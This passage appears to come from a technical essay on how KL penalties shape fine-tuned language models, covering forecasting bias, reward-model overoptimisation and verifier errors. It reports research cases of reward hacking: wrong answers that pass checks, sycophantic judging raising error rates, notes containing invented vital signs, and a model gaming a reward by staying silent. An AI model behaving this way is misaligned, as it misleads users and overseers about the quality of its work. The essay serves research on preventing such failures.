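The results of 0.55 and 0.57 match the two standard ways of pooling forecasts. The linear pool is the weighted average, Σ wᵢpᵢ, and it minimises the weighted sum of KL(pᵢ‖p). The logarithmic pool raises each forecast to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. It minimises the weighted sum of KL(p‖pᵢ). *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes short proofs that the pools minimise these sums. It calls KL(pᵢ‖p) the "reverse"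 divergence, whereas *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls it "forward", so the name alone doesn't show which formula is meant.

For a yes/no event, the logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log odds, so a near-zero forecast has far more influence on it than on the linear pool. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), with forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. Likewise, the order of the two policies in the fine-tuning penalty makes it hard for the trained model to give an answer often if the reference policy almost never gives it.

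### A model that writes its forecast as text

A language model usually writes some reasoning and then a number. The KL penalty compares how often the model writes each possible text, including the reasoning, with how often the reference policy would. It does not directly compare the number with a reference forecast.

Suppose the reference policy's forecasts for a question vary from one attempt to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's belief after training is 0.8, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The best policy gives the forecast p a weight of

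exp(−(p − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.1²)) × exp(−(p − 0.8)²/β).

If β is 0.02, both factors are bell curves of the same width, so their product is centred halfway between them, at 0.65. More generally, for a reference policy with mean m and standard deviation s, the mean forecast is

(βm + 2s²b) / (β + 2s²),

ignoring the small probability that the curve puts outside 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the expected Brier score minus the best possible one.

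| β | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| **0.02** | **0.65** | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.071 |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The calculation holds even though the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the number. Because the reward depends only on the number, the optimal policy has the same distribution of reasoning for each number as the reference policy.

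Scoring the forecast relative to a market price would leave the mean at 0.65, because it adds the same constant to every answer's reward, which changes only Z. But in the yes/no example, the subtracted term, ln q, was different for each answer.

The pull toward the reference policy is stronger when that policy's forecasts vary less, whether or not they are accurate. With β still at 0.02, the mean forecast stays at 0.51 if the reference policy's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.02, but rises to 0.74 if the standard deviation is 0.2. A model that gives nearly the same wrong forecast every time before training is therefore hard to correct.

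From outside, the result looks like strategic herding. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out of their training to avoid this pull.

A strong penalty can make training easier. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. They measured its total shortfall from the policy that is best when the penalty is counted. Under a strong penalty, this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, much more slowly than under a weak one, where it grows roughly with the square root of that number. They caution that a learner that does well by this measure may do poorly on reward alone.

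### Why developers accept the pull

A reward model only estimates what people want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the damage from the reward model's errors. A reward model learns from comparisons of ordinary answers, so its ratings are most reliable for similar answers. The penalty keeps the language model from moving far toward answers whose ratings are unreliable.

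Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem with early models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The gold score from reinforcement learning followed

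d(a − c ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1).

In these experiments, at any given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not change the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score only by making training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

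The same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula from Gao and colleagues also fits the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The study measured true quality using GPT-4's judgements.

More recent work estimates how far a model should move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

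σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and s the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, moving further can't raise the bound and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The safe distance therefore grows very slowly. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the gain is proportional to the square root of ln M, 500 times as much data raises it by about 40%.

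Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A curve based on the square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward when the preference labels were consistent, and about 95–96% when they were noisy. A curve based on plain ln M fit almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed sample instead of training a new policy.

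Developers can also update the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed reference policy with one that developers periodically replace with the newest model. By the exponential formula, i rounds of full training with such resets should give the same result as one round with the penalty weight divided by i. In the experiments, gradually lowering the weight did improve on a fixed weight, but resets worked better still, so the result evidently depends on the path of training as well as the optimum. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to the reset policy staying close to the good answers found in the previous round.

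### Rare answers with enormous errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. The errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose an answer from the reference policy has a reward above t with probability 1/t². A reward above a million then has probability one in a trillion. A model that writes such an answer once in 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability were instead e⁻ᵗ, so that the reward distribution was not heavy-tailed, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

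Kwa and colleagues proved the general result that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may be no more useful than the reference policy. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit.

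Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that wrote the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while diverging from the reference model by 13.35 nats. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, so the favourable result may not apply to these models either.

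A bounded reward can't have heavy tails, though it can still be wrong. The Brier score is always between 0 and 1, as is a reward from a program that marks answers right or wrong.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Many developers now reward a model with 1 if a program accepts its answer and 0 if not. The program may compare the answer with a known solution or run the model's code on tests. Some wrong answers pass, and a model that learns to produce them is reward hacking.

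The KL penalty cannot help the model distinguish accepted wrong answers from correct ones. The exponential formula multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. If the reference policy gives a correct answer 40% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% and a rejected answer 50%, correct answers remain four times as likely as accepted wrong ones after fine-tuning.

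| Policy | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Best policy as β approaches 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In every row, one accepted answer in five is wrong. A stronger penalty reduces wrong accepted answers only by reducing correct ones in proportion.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a broader limit. The checking program's marks, and the rest of the training record, are the same whichever accepted answers are really correct. So no method that relies on that record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The paper adds audits, in which someone checks which answers in a sample of the accepted ones are really correct. A correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct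 answers in simple simulations and in a language model.

Actual training does not follow the exponential formula exactly, and it can raise or lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, without relying on a KL penalty. For each problem, the checking program accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers before training. This share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and rose to 16.0% on average when it was the same for all 64.

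The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the others, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. Giving every problem its own parameters removed the effect. The 16.0% average is weak evidence of amplification, because one of the ten runs ended at 56% and the median was 11%, below the starting share. With three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

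Errors that give a wrong answer a higher reward than the correct one are worse, since the exponential formula then raises the wrong answer's share. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, gave a model trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time. They then calculated the best policy when the rewards came from a judge, which was the same model instructed to reward agreement with the user. With β at 0.25, that policy was wrong 37.7% of the time.

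Wrong answers were too rare for ordinary checking to reveal the problem. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge's ratings on a sample of answers and repeated the calculation. With 256 labels on the original model's typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%. They then sampled from a distribution designed to cover what the model might write after training against slightly different judges. With 256 labels on those answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%, which was lower than its initial value.

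They found a similar pattern when they trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, this time a separate model, rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure. They had a stronger model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. The original model invented three or more vital signs in 1.6% of its notes. Training raised this share to 19.8% when the eight labelled notes were typical ones, and lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the better-targeted sample. Another language model, not a physician, decided which findings were invented and how good the notes were.

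A larger penalty weight would have limited these errors, but it would have limited improvements too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes rewarding a model for its own certainty about its answers. A penalty weight of 0.005 slowed the growth of that certainty but did not fully prevent the model's performance from getting worse.

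### A reference that allows bad behaviour

The penalty also relies on the reference policy behaving acceptably. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, object that the reference policy is usually only a prediction of what trustworthy people would write. A careful predictor gives some probability to things those people would never do, because it can't rule them out. Suppose the predictor gives a 5% chance to an action that a trusted person never takes. A trained model that matches the predictor exactly will take that action 5% of the time, and its KL divergence will be zero from the predictor but infinite from the person.

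Training can also make such actions much more common with a limited increase in KL divergence. If the reference policy does something with probability δ, a model that always does it has a KL divergence of ln(1/δ). A total limit of 10 nats therefore allows a one-in-22,000 behaviour to become certain. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an idealised predictor in a situation unlike any before, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward has only a small KL divergence. The bound depends on how simply one can describe the reward and the new situation. More data does not directly tighten the bound, although it does make simple new situations rarer.

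Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The model in training played a teacher and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation had a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Starting the silence used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used very little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat model's 89% of the time.

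Making the conversations longer while keeping the total allowance fixed reduced the allowance per token but did not make silence less frequent. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model still behaves like its reference. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that gives each action no more probability than any plausible model of the trusted person would, and asks for help when those models disagree. They proved that staying close to this policy keeps a model close to the trusted person, with high probability, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build it.

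### Outcomes and learned rewards

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty differs from forecasting in what the reward measures. Forecasts are scored against outcomes, such as whether a central bank cuts interest rates, that don't depend on the score. With a proper score and enough new questions, the forecaster that reports the true probabilities gets the best average, however far those probabilities are from the reference. A learned reward has no such guarantee, because training the language model for longer doesn't correct the reward's errors and pushes the model towards answers the reward overrates. The KL penalty can do more good than harm in this case by preventing some of that exploitation, but under a proper score on true outcomes it only biases the forecast.

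Accepting a little bias can still be worthwhile when there are few outcomes. Suppose the true chance is 80%, the reference is 30%, and a model estimates the chance from ten outcomes. A weighted average of that estimate and the reference has the lowest expected squared error when the reference has a weight of about 6%. With 100 outcomes, the best weight is about 0.6%. A penalty that fixes the weight at 50%, like the one that produced a forecast of 55%, would be far too strong in either case.

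A market price is itself a forecast, so the difference in scores shows whether the forecaster improved on it, whereas the KL divergence from a reference policy measures only how much the model has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the divergence without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

Outcomes are a true standard only if someone records them correctly and the forecaster cannot see or influence them. In the training by Turtel and colleagues, a separate system read later news to decide whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts. If that system makes systematic mistakes, a forecaster trained on its decisions will learn to predict those mistakes too.
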